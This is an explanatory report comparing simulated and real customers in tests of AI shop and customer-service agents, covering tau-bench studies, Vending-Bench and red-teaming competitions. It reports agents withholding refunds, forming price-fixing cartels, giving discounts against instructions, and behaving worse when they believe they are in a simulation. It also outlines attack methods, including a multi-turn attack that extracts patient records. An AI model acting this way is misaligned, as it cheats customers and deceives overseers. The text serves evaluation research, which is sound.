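This check is quick and objective, but it works only if every task has a single correct outcome. Yao and colleagues therefore ran each instruction with an agent and rewrote it until the customer's choices could lead to only one outcome. This excludes haggling, because if Mei could talk the agent into 10% off a chair, the correct final database would depend on how well she argued. Some tasks do require the agent to refuse a request, such as a change to a basic economy ticket, but the policy determines the correct response.

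When Yao and colleagues removed the shop's policy from the agent's instructions, GPT-4o's success rate fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, which suggests that the agent had mostly been relying on common sense. Removing the airline's policy, which has more arbitrary rules, lowered the rate from 33.2% to 10.8%.

Developers have also checked whether simulated customers follow their instructions. Reviewers for *τ²-Bench* (2025), the successor, found errors by the simulated customer in 40% of shop conversations and 47% of airline conversations. Most did no harm, but they made the task impossible for the agent in 12% of shop conversations and 13% of airline conversations. *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a later version, reports errors this serious in only 4 of 194 conversations. The final database check can miss other mistakes. *ARGUS* (2026) shows that a conversation can end with the correct database even though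 the simulated customer broke its script and took a shortcut.

All of this concerns whether the model stays in its role. A simulated Mei could follow her instruction perfectly and still behave quite differently from a person given the same instruction.

### The same tasks with 451 people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, an online panel, to play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks. Three people did each task, for a total of 495 conversations. The agent was always GPT-5.2. The researchers also tested it with 31 language models playing the customer, including four that other developers had trained to imitate users or people.

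The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with one of them. It therefore failed about 1.6 times as often with people (36.4% of tasks) as with that simulator (22.2%).

Zhou and colleagues say that simulators create an "easy mode" for the agents they test. But agents succeeded less often with the four models specially trained to simulate users than with real people, which the researchers attribute to those models' trouble following complicated roles. An agent will probably fail if a simulated customer garbles its request, but that doesn't make the customer realistic.

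### Manners and patience

As a customer, GPT-4o was much politer than people were, using a word such as "please" or "thanks" in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% of theirs. People were much more likely to write very short messages. They used three words or fewer in 29.0% of their messages, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's.

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name and postcode. The person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and the agent failed to find the account. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the same details in a full sentence, said it unfortunately didn't remember the order number, and later thanked the agent for handling everything. It finished in three messages, while the person took eight.

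In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference in politeness. They gave 18 of the τ-bench shop tasks to roughly 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. GPT-4o served as both the agent and the simulated customer. Polite words appeared in 39.2% of the simulator's messages and 19.9% of people's. The simulator also asked questions roughly twice as often as people did.

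Zhou and colleagues call simulators too wordy, but Seshadri and colleagues found that their simulator averaged 13.4 words per message, compared with about 12.5 for American participants. Both findings could be right, because someone who alternates between two-word answers and long explanations can have the same average as someone who writes twelve words every time.

Simulated customers also tend to give their information sooner. On a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini used 43% of all its words in its first two messages, while people used 32%. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern when it compared 2,124 conversations by 146 people with 1,856 simulated ones about planning trips, meals, gifts and lessons. People usually worked step by step, while simulators more often asked for a complete plan at the start, except when choosing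 gifts. The people talked to GPT models and others such as Claude and Gemini, while the simulated users talked only to GPT models, but that can't easily explain a difference in how the conversations opened.

An agent that gets all the details of a request at once doesn't need to work out what is missing, ask for it, or remember the unfinished request while the customer looks for an order number.

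Some simulators expressed uncertainty more often than people did, and others less often. GPT-4o hedged in 14.6% of its messages, compared with 7.3% for people. In one exchange task, it wrote that it was crossing its fingers and might be cursed with bad luck. UserLM-8b, one of the specially trained models, hedged in only 3.0% of its messages and expressed certainty in 10.6%, compared with 1.0% for people.

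People's reactions to mistakes are closer to the pressure Claudius faced. In an airline task, the customer wanted to change a trip from New York to Chicago, but the conversation turned to the wrong reservation. The person repeated that it was the wrong one. GPT-4o, playing the customer, was told that a reservation was for a trip between Seattle and Dallas, apologised, and told the agent to add three bags to it anyway. Across all tasks, GPT-4o changed its approach or asked for something else in 19.1% of messages, compared with 8.4% for people. Another participant called the situation "ridiculous" and demanded to know why the agent couldn't waive the fees. An agent has to keep refusing that customer, whereas a customer who politely suggests an alternative removes the pressure.

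The evidence on frustration is weaker than the evidence on politeness. Zhou and colleagues counted words across whole conversations without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake. On the 50-task subset, words such as "annoyed" appeared in 1.3% of people's messages and the same share of GPT-5-mini's. The quarrelsome customers in the paper are examples the researchers chose, so they don't show how common such customers were.

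### Scoring the likeness

To compare 31 simulators, Zhou and colleagues turned these differences into scores. For each habit, such as writing short messages, they computed a Dice score:

Dice = 100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

*M* is the model's rate and *H* is the human rate. The score is 100 if the two rates are equal and 0 if one is zero and the other isn't. For GPT-4o's short messages it is 100 × 2 × 1.0 / (1.0 + 29.0), or about 7. For its polite messages it is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. The politeness rates are further apart in percentage points, but they score higher because the score depends on the ratio between the rates, and GPT-4o wrote short messages only about a thirtieth as often as people did.

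The researchers averaged the Dice scores within four groups of habits: communication style, the pattern of giving information, clarification, and reaction to errors.

They also measured whether the agent succeeded on the same kinds of task with a simulator as with people. For this they sorted the tasks into five groups by difficulty and calculated an expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (*n* / *N*) × |*s* − *h*|

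Here *n* is the number of tasks in a group, *N* is the total number of tasks, and *s* and *h* are the agent's success rates in that group with the simulator and with people. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. The agent succeeds on 90% of the easy tasks and 50% of the hard tasks with a simulator, and on 80% of the easy tasks and 60% of the hard tasks with people. Its overall success rate is 70% in both cases, but the calibration error is 0.10.

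The last component comes from a survey in which people rated the agent after each conversation, for example on its efficiency and whether they would use it again. Language models also rated the agent, usually more highly than people did. GPT-5.1 overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale and its overall performance by 18%, but it gave slightly lower ratings than people did for whether the task was complete.

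The User-Sim Index is the plain average of six numbers between 0 and 100: the four habit scores, the agreement on ratings, and 100 × (1 − ECE). The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. People scored 92.7 when the researchers compared the three groups of participants with one another, so even a perfect simulator would be unlikely to score 100.

| Part of the index | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
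|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 26.4 |
| Information pattern | 97.9 | 86.6 | 71.2 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 50.8 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 48.9 |
| Agreement on ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.7 |
| Calibration, 100 × (1 − ECE) | 91.9 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| **User-Sim Index** | **92.7** | **76.0** | **60.3** |

Communication style accounts for over 40% of the gap between DeepSeek-V3.1 and people. The model scored within six points of people on reaction to errors.

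Claude 3.7 Sonnet fits the idea of an easy mode less well. It wrote much less like a person than DeepSeek-V3.1 did, but it matched people's results on easy and hard tasks as closely as two groups of people matched each other. So sounding human and predicting success with humans seem to be partly separate abilities. The study also can't show that politeness or early information caused the higher success rates, because the simulators differed in many other ways.

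Averaging is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know what customers can talk an agent into. The habit scores compare a typical simulated conversation with a typical human one. A simulator that reproduced most of the newsroom's customers exactly would therefore score very well even if it left out the two who got the shop's prices down to zero, and with them nearly everything that mattered to the shop.

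### Stronger models and better instructions

Zhou and colleagues found no reliable tendency for more capable models to play customers better outside OpenAI's GPT series. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2 on the index, below the older and much smaller Claude 3 Haiku at 61.8. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, below Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7.

*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) had already argued that better assistants make worse simulated users, and it tested a likely reason, that they go along with the other speaker too easily. When the assistant said it didn't know the answer to the user's question and suggested another subject, GPT-4o, playing the user, stuck to its question in only 71% of cases. In another test, GPT-4o asked a multiple-choice question and the assistant asked it to supply the answer itself. GPT-4o did so about 60% of the time.

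Naous and colleagues suspect that simulated users give up too easily because of sycophancy. If they are right, a simulated haggler stops haggling for the same reason that an agent gives in to a real one. A customer who changes the subject at the first suggestion would not have worn Claudius down as Katherine Long did in the newsroom.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether better instructions would help by telling GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11% on the same tasks. But it hedged in 13% of messages, up from 7%, while people hedged in 6%. It also used emotional words half as often as before, even though the instructions had asked for frustration. The calibration error grew from 0.18 to 0.29, and the index fell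 from 70.9 to 64.6. The test covered only one prompt and one model, so it shows only that a prompt listing sensible human habits can make a simulator less human overall.

Seshadri and colleagues made a simpler change, telling the simulator to use polite words at most once or twice in a conversation. The agent's success rate fell from 50.0% to 46.7%, a difference of three conversations out of 90. The simulator then predicted results more accurately for Indian and Kenyan participants but less accurately for Nigerian ones. These results weakly support the idea that politeness makes the agent's job easier.

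Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, got a much more encouraging result. They collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine different models on maths problems or on documents such as emails and blog posts, then had GPT-4o play those people. Real maths students wrote 15.5 words per message. GPT-4o wrote 89.5 with basic instructions and 23.5 with a detailed profile of the student. Profiles also brought the ratings of the assistants closer to human ratings. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order, rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for maths and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents.

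Zhou and colleagues cite this work as evidence that profiles alone are unreliable, which is odd because its main finding is that profiles helped. The two results are compatible, though, because the instructions differed. Dou and colleagues built each profile from the conversation of the person the model was to imitate, including details such as how long that person's messages were and how they gave feedback. The prompt for GPT-5-mini described people in general, although individuals differ in how uncertain, curt and frustrated they are. Dou and colleagues also found that the model followed the instructions about interaction less well when the profile was more detailed.

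They also measured something different, a rank correlation, which shows whether a simulator puts assistants in the right order. If every assistant scored 14 points higher with simulated users than with people, the order would be the same and the correlation would be perfect. That may be enough for a developer choosing between two models, but a shop owner couldn't use it to estimate how often the chosen model will fail.

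### A model trained on users

Naous and colleagues instead trained a model, UserLM-8b, to be a user from the start. They used about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT to teach it to predict what the person would write next. It was far better than GPT-4o at recognising when a real user would have ended the conversation. It also made demands that weren't part of its assigned goal in 43.8% of its simulated conversations, compared with 1.1% of GPT-4o's. In a programming task, for example, it might insist that the function be named "rabbit".

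As the assistant on 65 maths and programming tasks, GPT-4o scored 74.6% on average when it also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues regard the lower score as more realistic. They may be right, but they didn't have people do those tasks, so there is no human score to compare it with.

UserLM-8b scored only 62.0 on the index when Zhou and colleagues tested it as a τ-bench customer, and it sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. It is a small model trained with brief summaries of what users wanted, while τ-bench gives it a page of facts and conditions to keep track of. The result shows that a simulator can lower an agent's score for reasons unrelated to realism, but it doesn't refute the method. The extra demands are still the closest these studies come to simulating a customer with ideas of their own.

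### Too easy or too hard

Tests with simulated users can understate as well as overstate how often an agent succeeds with real people. Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 tasks on which GPT-4o averaged a 50% success rate when it played both the agent and the user. With American participants, its success rate was 45.2%. The overall gap was only about five points because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The agent succeeded with people 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five simulated attempts, and 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had failed all five.

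The result for the hardest tasks is partly due to how the researchers chose them. An agent with a true success rate of 15% on a task has about a 44% chance of failing it five times in a row, and it will then look better in almost any later test, whether or not the test uses real people. Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by judging difficulty from the average over all 31 simulators.

Changing the model that simulates the customer can affect an agent's success rate as much as changing the agent. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 shop tasks and changed only the simulated customer. The agent succeeded on 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

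*CUEing User Simulators* (2026), a newer comparison on *τ²-Bench*, also found that simulated customers can be easier or harder for agents to serve than real people. Agents succeeded 61% of the time with people. With simulated customers that used no special method, they succeeded 70% of the time when GPT 5.4 Mini played the customer and 40% when the small model Llama 3.1 8B did.

The simulator's accuracy also depends on which people it represents. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, the agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks with white American speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black American speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap was widest among people aged 55 and over, whose success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. The simulator was also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with a calibration error of 20.3 points, compared with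 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English. A developer who tested only with the simulator would not learn that the agent served some customers much worse than others.

### Whose mistake it was

People can fail these tasks even when the agent makes no mistakes. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulators. For example, a participant who misreads Mei's instruction and asks for a refund on the chair will fail the task, whereas a real customer in Mei's position would know what she wanted. Mistakes like this probably account for some of the 36.4% failure rate in the Zhou study, although the researchers removed conversations in which people seemed careless.

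*CUEing User Simulators* reports a success rate of 75% with people and 81% with GPT 5.4 Mini after excluding failures that its reviewers attributed to the customer or to the test itself. Excluding them narrowed the gap from nine points to six, so mistakes by participants explain only part of it.

The database check's results also often differ from people's own judgments of success. In the Zhou study, people considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check. They considered it unsuccessful or only partly successful in a third of the conversations that passed. If the 63.6% success rate covers the same 495 conversations, the customer's judgment differed from the check's result in roughly 230 of them, or nearly half.

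Neither is clearly the better judge. Customers can't see the database, so they may believe an agent that wrongly says it has issued a refund. They may also give the agent a lower rating for correctly refusing a request. The second problem would be serious in a shop where customers pressure the agent, because those who got the most out of Claudius would presumably have given it excellent ratings.

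### Actors with assigned goals

In the Zhou study, every participant played an assigned customer and was told who the customer was, what they wanted and what they would settle for. The study therefore measures how people pursue a goal they have been given, but it can't show what goals they would have chosen or what schemes they would have invented to reach them.

The studies' rules discouraged participants from making things up. Zhou and colleagues kept only conversations that passed a screening by GPT-5, which checked, among other things, that participants had not made up facts missing from their instructions. Seshadri and colleagues told participants not to make up information, and Wang and colleagues told theirs to keep strictly to the assigned requirements. Inventing a company rule, as Rob Barry did in the newsroom, would have gone against the instructions or screening criteria in all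 three studies.

Those rules make sense because a comparison between people and simulators needs both to attempt the same task. But the people who build simulated customers apply much the same standard. *τ-Knowledge* checked for serious errors such as made-up verification details and departures from the assigned goal, though a person who did these things in an office would be bluffing or changing plans. *InfoPO* (2026) includes instructions that tell simulated *τ²-Bench* customers to "Be helpful and cooperative". That suits a customer getting a phone repaired, but someone following it would not have attempted Long's boardroom coup.

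The participants had little reason to scheme anyway. As in the laboratory experiments, they acted alone and had little to gain, since they couldn't keep any refund. Participants in the study by Dou and colleagues had more freedom, because they chose their own maths problem or writing topic, but they also had little to gain from tricking a maths tutor.

The figure of 1.6 times as many failures is therefore hard to apply to a shop like Claudius's. It may be too high for ordinary customers, who know their own situation better than an actor does. It also doesn't measure the risk from customers who are trying to get something for nothing. A simulator could match people on every habit in the index, including two-word replies, and still never forge the minutes of a board meeting. A designer who thinks of such a scheme can write it into the simulator's hidden instruction, as builders of deliberately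 hostile simulators do.

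## Simulated adversaries and human red teams

Test designers can script a difficult customer or pay people to attack an agent. The simulated business that the office shop grew out of had nobody who could haggle, although such simulations seem the natural place for difficult customers.

### Customers made from a formula

In *Vending-Bench*, a formula buys the snacks. For each product, GPT-4o picks a normal price, the number of items that sell per day at that price, and the price elasticity, which is how strongly sales respond to a change in price. Software then calculates each day's sales. In simplified form:

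sales = *b* × (1 + *e* × (*p* − *r*) / *r*)

Here *b* is the normal daily sales, *e* is the elasticity, *p* is the agent's price and *r* is the normal price. The software adjusts the result for the weekday, the month and the weather, so the machine sells more on a sunny June weekend than on a rainy Monday in February. It also raises sales for a varied selection, lowers them for an overcrowded one and adds random noise.

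Suppose a shop buys cans for $1 and normally sells ten a day at $2, with an elasticity of −1.5. A 20% discount raises sales to 13 cans but lowers daily profit from $10 to $7.80. The agent sees the sales the next morning and can put the price back up. No customer complains or asks for yesterday's price, so even a very sycophantic agent could set sensible prices here.

The agent looks up real wholesalers and emails them, and GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies the next day, using facts about each company from a web search. The agent is the customer in these exchanges, so it can practise asking for a lower price but not refusing a customer who asks for one.

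Agents in this simulation failed mostly by losing track of their own business. Claude 3.5 Sonnet started each of its five runs with $500 and ended with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But in its shortest run, it wrongly thought a delivery had arrived, failed to stock the machine and decided to close the business. When it kept being charged the $2 daily fee, it reported a cybercrime to the FBI. Petersson told Latent Space that its messages grew more frantic when the FBI didn't answer, which nobody had programmed it to do. In a real office, someone would probably have told the agent that its delivery was still on the way, but the simulation included neither helpful people nor hagglers.

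### Dishonest suppliers and unpaid refunds

Andon Labs drew on its real vending machines when it designed Vending-Bench 2, the successor to its first test. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the new test lasts a simulated year and adds hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The test still simulates the purchases, but the agent now also hears from some of its customers. According to Futurism, suppliers may try to exploit the agent, and even trusted ones can go out of business. GPT-5.1 struggled mostly because it trusted its suppliers too much, and once paid one before receiving an order specification.

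These suppliers are the closest the simulation comes to the people who lied to Claudius. But an agent can protect itself from the suppliers by comparing quotes or buying elsewhere. A shop can't replace a dishonest customer as easily, and it may still want their business.

In Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version of Vending-Bench, each agent runs its own vending machine and can email its rivals. The agents undercut each other, make deals and sometimes lie. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in five runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten even if the two models were equally likely to form cartels.

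In a 2026 talk on *Vending-Bench*, Petersson ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first, GLM-5.2 second and GPT-5.5 third. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported a record average final balance of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5 in August. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in a year on Vending-Bench 2, so even the best models fall well short.

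An agent with a high balance doesn't necessarily deal well with customers. Over six Arena runs, Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, paid $655 and, according to TechRepublic, still won. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and carried no clear penalty. Opus 4.6 had earlier promised a customer a refund for a faulty product and never paid it. The founders told Latent Space that, in its reasoning, the model had considered skipping the refund because "every dollar matters".

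Opus 5 may well have been right about the penalty, since a simulated customer who gets no reply can't complain to a channel full of colleagues. The agents could report problems to simulated management, but it sent the same automatic reply to every message and never intervened.

Agents in the real shops, by contrast, were too lenient. Refunds at Anthropic's shop tripled under Seymour Cash, and Andon Labs found that its office agents gave discounts against their instructions. The older models in those shops can't be the whole explanation, because Fable 5 showed the same contrast. It considered not paying a customer in the simulation, but when it ran the San Francisco store in July, it readily excused an employee who had opened 91 minutes late.

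An employee who oversleeps is a different case from a customer who claims a refund, and the agents also had different instructions. In the Arena, they were told to make more money than the other models. The founders observed that agents became more aggressive the more strongly the instructions stressed profit, and stopped misbehaving when told that only their ethics would count. Still, someone who had seen only the Arena results would have wrongly expected the San Francisco shopkeeper to be stingy, and prepared for that.

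Petersson thinks it is practically impossible to mimic real customers perfectly, and his examples from the Stockholm café support him. While Gemini ran the café, it agreed to a customer's request for a 99% discount, which was partly why Andon Labs replaced it with GPT-5.5. The new model was much harder to manipulate, but it also turned down an influencer who offered to advertise the café to 17,000 followers in exchange for something free. Petersson thought the offer seemed worthwhile, though nobody knows whether it would have been. Neither a demand formula nor a refund email would have revealed this difference between the two models.

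*AutoVend* points to newer evaluations that trace gains and losses to particular actions instead of reporting only a final balance. These evaluations could measure how much hagglers cost a shop if the simulation included customers who argue.

### Simulated customers who attack a policy

Customer-service tests already contain conversations, so a designer can make the simulated customer hostile by changing its hidden instruction. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025) applies this idea to τ-bench, whose simulated customers pursue their own requests but don't plot against the company. The paper introduces CRAFT, a team of agents that tries to get a customer-service agent to break its employer's policy. It also describes how to turn tests of whether an agent completes its task into tests of whether an attack succeeds.

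Suppose an airline doesn't allow changes to basic economy tickets. In an ordinary test, the customer asks for a change and the agent should refuse. In a hostile version, the customer's only goal is to get the change made, and the attack succeeds if the agent makes it. Both tests can use the same policy and agent, so the ordinary test provides a baseline.

Testers need that baseline because agents also break rules when nobody is pressuring them. GPT-4o originally completed only a third of τ-bench's airline tasks, even though the simulated customers meant no harm. Suppose an agent wrongly allows 20 changes in 100 ordinary conversations and 50 in 100 hostile ones. Pressure then probably accounts for about 30 of those 50 mistakes.

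A low attack success rate is harder to interpret, because it could mean the agent is firm or the attacker is weak. Naous and colleagues found that language models tend to give up too easily when they play users. A team of attacking agents may be more persistent, for example if one keeps track of the goal while another writes the messages. But if the attackers are too agreeable, the test will make the agent look safer than it is.

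Counting only successful attacks also gives a perfect score to an agent that refuses everything. Testers can avoid this by also running ordinary tasks and reporting both results. GPT-5.5 would have looked excellent in the café if Andon Labs had counted only the discounts the model refused and left out the influencer case.

A simulated attacker can look for ways around a written policy, but this kind of test can't count violations where nobody has written a rule. τ-bench gives its agents written rules on whether a customer can change a ticket. The office shops had no comparable rule on whether someone could buy $50 of credit for $1, or whether a colleague who reported a theft could become the shop's security officer.

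### Attacks for prize money

In organised red teaming, people can invent their own methods of attack. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a large public competition in which security researchers from around the world attacked AI agents for money on an online platform, the Gray Swan Arena. The competition covered, among other things, malicious code, misinformation, violent or unlawful content, and images meant to get round a model's safeguards. The organisers add contestants' attacks to open benchmarks so that other developers can test their models against them.

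In one example from the competition, a user takes several messages to get a medical assistant to open and disclose another patient's records. The attacker is the agent's own user and writes to it directly, much as Claudius's customers did, although the organisers call this a prompt injection. But this request is easier to judge than a request for a discount, as were the dangerous requests that Claudius refused.

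A competition with many contestants is good at finding rare failures. If an agent resists 98% of attacks and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 35 times has about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once. A hundred such people are practically certain to find a weakness. Office customers who try to fool an agent several times a day have much the same advantage. A program can also make thousands of attempts, but if they are all variations on one idea, when one fails the others will tend to fail too.

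Counting successful attacks isn't enough to show whether people or programs make better attackers. A program may produce more breaches for the same money, because its attempts use only computing time, while people find more kinds of breach. Variety matters more to a business owner, since one repair may stop many versions of the same trick. A fair comparison would give both the same agents, targets and budget, and count distinct weaknesses as well as total successes.

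A benchmark can also replay recorded human attacks against each new model for little more than the cost of running the model. But a recorded attack doesn't change in response to what the new model says, and developers can train their models to resist attacks that are already public. A model may therefore do well on last year's attacks and still be vulnerable to a person who tries a new one.

Contestants choose their own words and methods, but the organisers choose the goals, because they must define a successful attack before they can award a prize for it. Several of the strangest events in the shops would have been unlikely goals. For example, few organisers would think to offer a prize for getting an agent to add marks out of ten to its messages, even though such marks seem to have distracted the Happy Hour agent from making a profit.

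Prize money also affects what people do once an attack works. A contestant has good reason to keep a method private while it can still win money, whereas Ben copied Mark's idea for cheap store credit in front of everyone. Contestants also have no reason to buy anything, but someone in an office can order crisps one day and try a trick the next, so the agent can't assume that everyone who writes to it is an attacker.

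### When an agent suspects a test

An agent that recognises its customers as simulated may treat them differently from real people. When Fable 5 considered withholding a payment, it reasoned that "customers are part of the simulation anyway". Andon Labs thinks the model often used this awareness to justify bad behaviour. In a separate experiment, Andon Labs' founders told an agent that it was in a simulation and that its actions affected nobody. Backlund told Latent Space that the agent then behaved even worse.

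That experiment is better evidence than the remark about customers, because the founders changed the instruction and saw the agent's behaviour change, though they gave no figures. The new instruction may also have worked as permission, since telling the agent that nobody can get hurt is close to telling it that anything is allowed.

Simulation awareness can't explain all of the misconduct. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and pursued it later in the same run. Opus 4.6's stated reasons for keeping the refund were money and time. Both models had an incentive to misbehave whether or not they thought the customers were real.

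Petersson also cites Anthropic's findings that models behave differently as they become more aware that they are in a simulation. A chart on his slides, which AI Engineer (2026) transcribed, plots misaligned behaviour against how openly Claude models suspected a test. The suspicion scale is meant to run from 1 to 10, but the axis stops at 2.2, so the chart gives little evidence about how a model behaves when it is sure it's in a test. It also counts only suspicions that the model states.

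An agent that suspects it is being tested could bias the results of tests with simulated customers in either direction. If it thinks nobody will be harmed, it may cheat a customer it would otherwise have paid, which makes it look greedier than it would be in a real shop. But it may also recognise an attack as a typical safety test and refuse a request it would have granted to a friendly colleague, which makes it look safer than it is.

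To make simulated tests more realistic, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave instructions, tool descriptions and code from real deployments to Petri, an automated auditor that tests how another model behaves. The average rate at which Petri's transcripts were judged more realistic than real interactions rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut its developers didn't intend, didn't change significantly.

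If each comparison paired one audit with one real interaction, a perfect imitation would be judged more realistic half the time, so the improved audits were still somewhat artificial. The result suggests that an unrealistic test needn't give a badly wrong answer. But it concerns reward hacking, and models may react more strongly when they suspect a customer is simulated than when they see signs that code comes from a test.

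Real businesses can look like tests too. Backlund pointed out that developers probably train models in many simulations presented as the real world, so it isn't obvious how a model will act when it really is in the real world. An agent running one of the office shops would have been largely correct to think its behaviour was being tested, even though the customers were real. Andon Labs staff secretly played the wholesaler, and customers offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks or tried to order a Cybertruck for a dollar.

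Customers could exploit this uncertainty. One of the podcast's hosts mentioned that people often tell their agents that something is only a test. If an agent relaxes its standards when it hears this, a customer can use the claim as they would an invented company rule. An agent that runs a shop should therefore keep the same standards whether or not it believes its customers are real.

### Copying a real business

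Andon Labs now tries to avoid the problem by copying a business while it is running. The copied agent keeps its real history of customers, orders and messages, and everything after the copy is simulated. Petersson says this greatly reduces signs that the agent suspects a simulation, especially in the first few turns. During his talk he asked a fresh copy of the San Francisco store's agent whether it was in a simulation, and it replied that it was running a very real store.

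The company used the method to replay an incident at one of its AI-run radio stations, where Gemini had agreed to someone's request for a song strongly associated with Nazi marches. It gave each model the same request 25 times. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 always refused. Those refusals don't rule out rare failures, because a model that would play the song one time in ten still has about a 7% chance of refusing all 25 requests.

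This method lets testers repeat a real person's request and count how often each model gives in. It suits a single request better than a long argument. If a model answers differently from the original agent, the real person's next message may no longer make sense, and a simulated person has to take over. Katherine Long's campaign in the newsroom took more than 140 messages. A copy made just before her last message could show how other models would have answered it, but they would start from a conversation in which Claudius had already made most of the concessions.

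### Which pressures the tests reproduce

The methods cover the four kinds of pressure unevenly.

| Method | Bargaining | Invented rules | Odd requests | Testing limits for fun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original *Vending-Bench* | Agent bargains with suppliers | No | No | No |
| Vending-Bench 2 and Arena | Agent bargains with suppliers and rivals | Partly, through dishonest suppliers | Not a main feature | No |
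| Simulated attacks on a policy | Only if the policy limits prices | Can include them | Only if the designer adds them | No |
| Human competitions | Only if a prize depends on it | Yes, if they help win a prize | Yes, if they help win a prize | Partly |
| Copies of real businesses | Can replay real examples | Can replay real examples | Can replay real examples | Can replay real examples |

Bargaining should be the easiest of these to simulate, because a designer only has to give a customer a secret maximum price and tell it to keep asking for less. But agents in Vending-Bench bargain mainly as buyers, and τ-bench leaves out haggling. This gap matters because customers at Andon Market asked for discounts more consistently than they did anything else.

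Tests work better for false claims of authority, because a written policy makes it clear when the agent has given in. Odd requests are easy to include once someone has thought of them. A designer who has read about the tungsten cubes can script a simulated customer who asks for one, but an agent that has learned to handle that request may still mishandle a different one, such as by agreeing to a contract for onions.

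Testing limits for fun is the hardest behavior to script, because people often discover their goal along the way. As far as Anthropic's account shows, the colleague who wanted a chief executive called "Big Dawg" had no plan to put Mihir in charge. A simulated customer instructed to get that job would have tested whether Claudius would give it away, but only if a designer had first imagined that the job was available.

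## What real people did that scripted counterparties leave out

A simulated customer may omit something real customers did because no designer could have specified it in advance, because simulating it would cost too much, or because nobody thought to include it. The reason matters because an oversight is usually easy to fix once noticed. The table groups eight things people did in the offices, the newsroom and the public shops by the main obstacle to simulating each.

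| What people did | Example | Can current simulators do it? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented goals midway | A vote on a name made Mihir chief executive | Mostly only changes that a designer scripted | Principle, where a test allows one correct outcome |
| Kept up pressure for days | An employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts | Rarely, because most tests cover one session | Cost |
| Shared what worked | Ben bought Mark's credit deal 1,000 times | Not when each customer talks to the agent alone | Omission |
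| Used local knowledge | Forged minutes named real colleagues | Only if the designer supplies it | Cost |
| Forged papers and identities | A copied Slack profile unlocked $5 MacBooks | Yes, given the right tools | Omission |
| Turned jokes into orders | One tungsten cube started a trend | The request, but not the trend | Principle |
| Corrected the agent | Baristas explained what an oven does to eggs | Yes, easily | Omission |
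| Lost interest | Anthropic's staff tired of asking for deals | Only on a schedule that someone sets | Omission |

### Goals that nobody assigned

The colleague who turned a vote on a name into a job for Mihir seems to have changed goals during the conversation. Simulated users in *AgentChangeBench* (2025), a customer-service test, also change goals, but the designers fix the sequence of goals beforehand and the users often announce the change. According to the paper, its five personas are fairly benign and don't yet include customers who are deceptive or push against a policy.

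Other researchers try to stop simulated users from changing goals at all. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025) examined 52 conversations, counted departures from the assigned goal as failures, and introduced a way of tracking the goal to reduce them. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026; a different group from the Zhou and colleagues who recruited 451 people to play customers) compare simulated users with the real people they represent, and class replacing the original goal as major drift. By these standards, a simulated customer who set out to name an executive and ended up appointing one would probably count as a failure.

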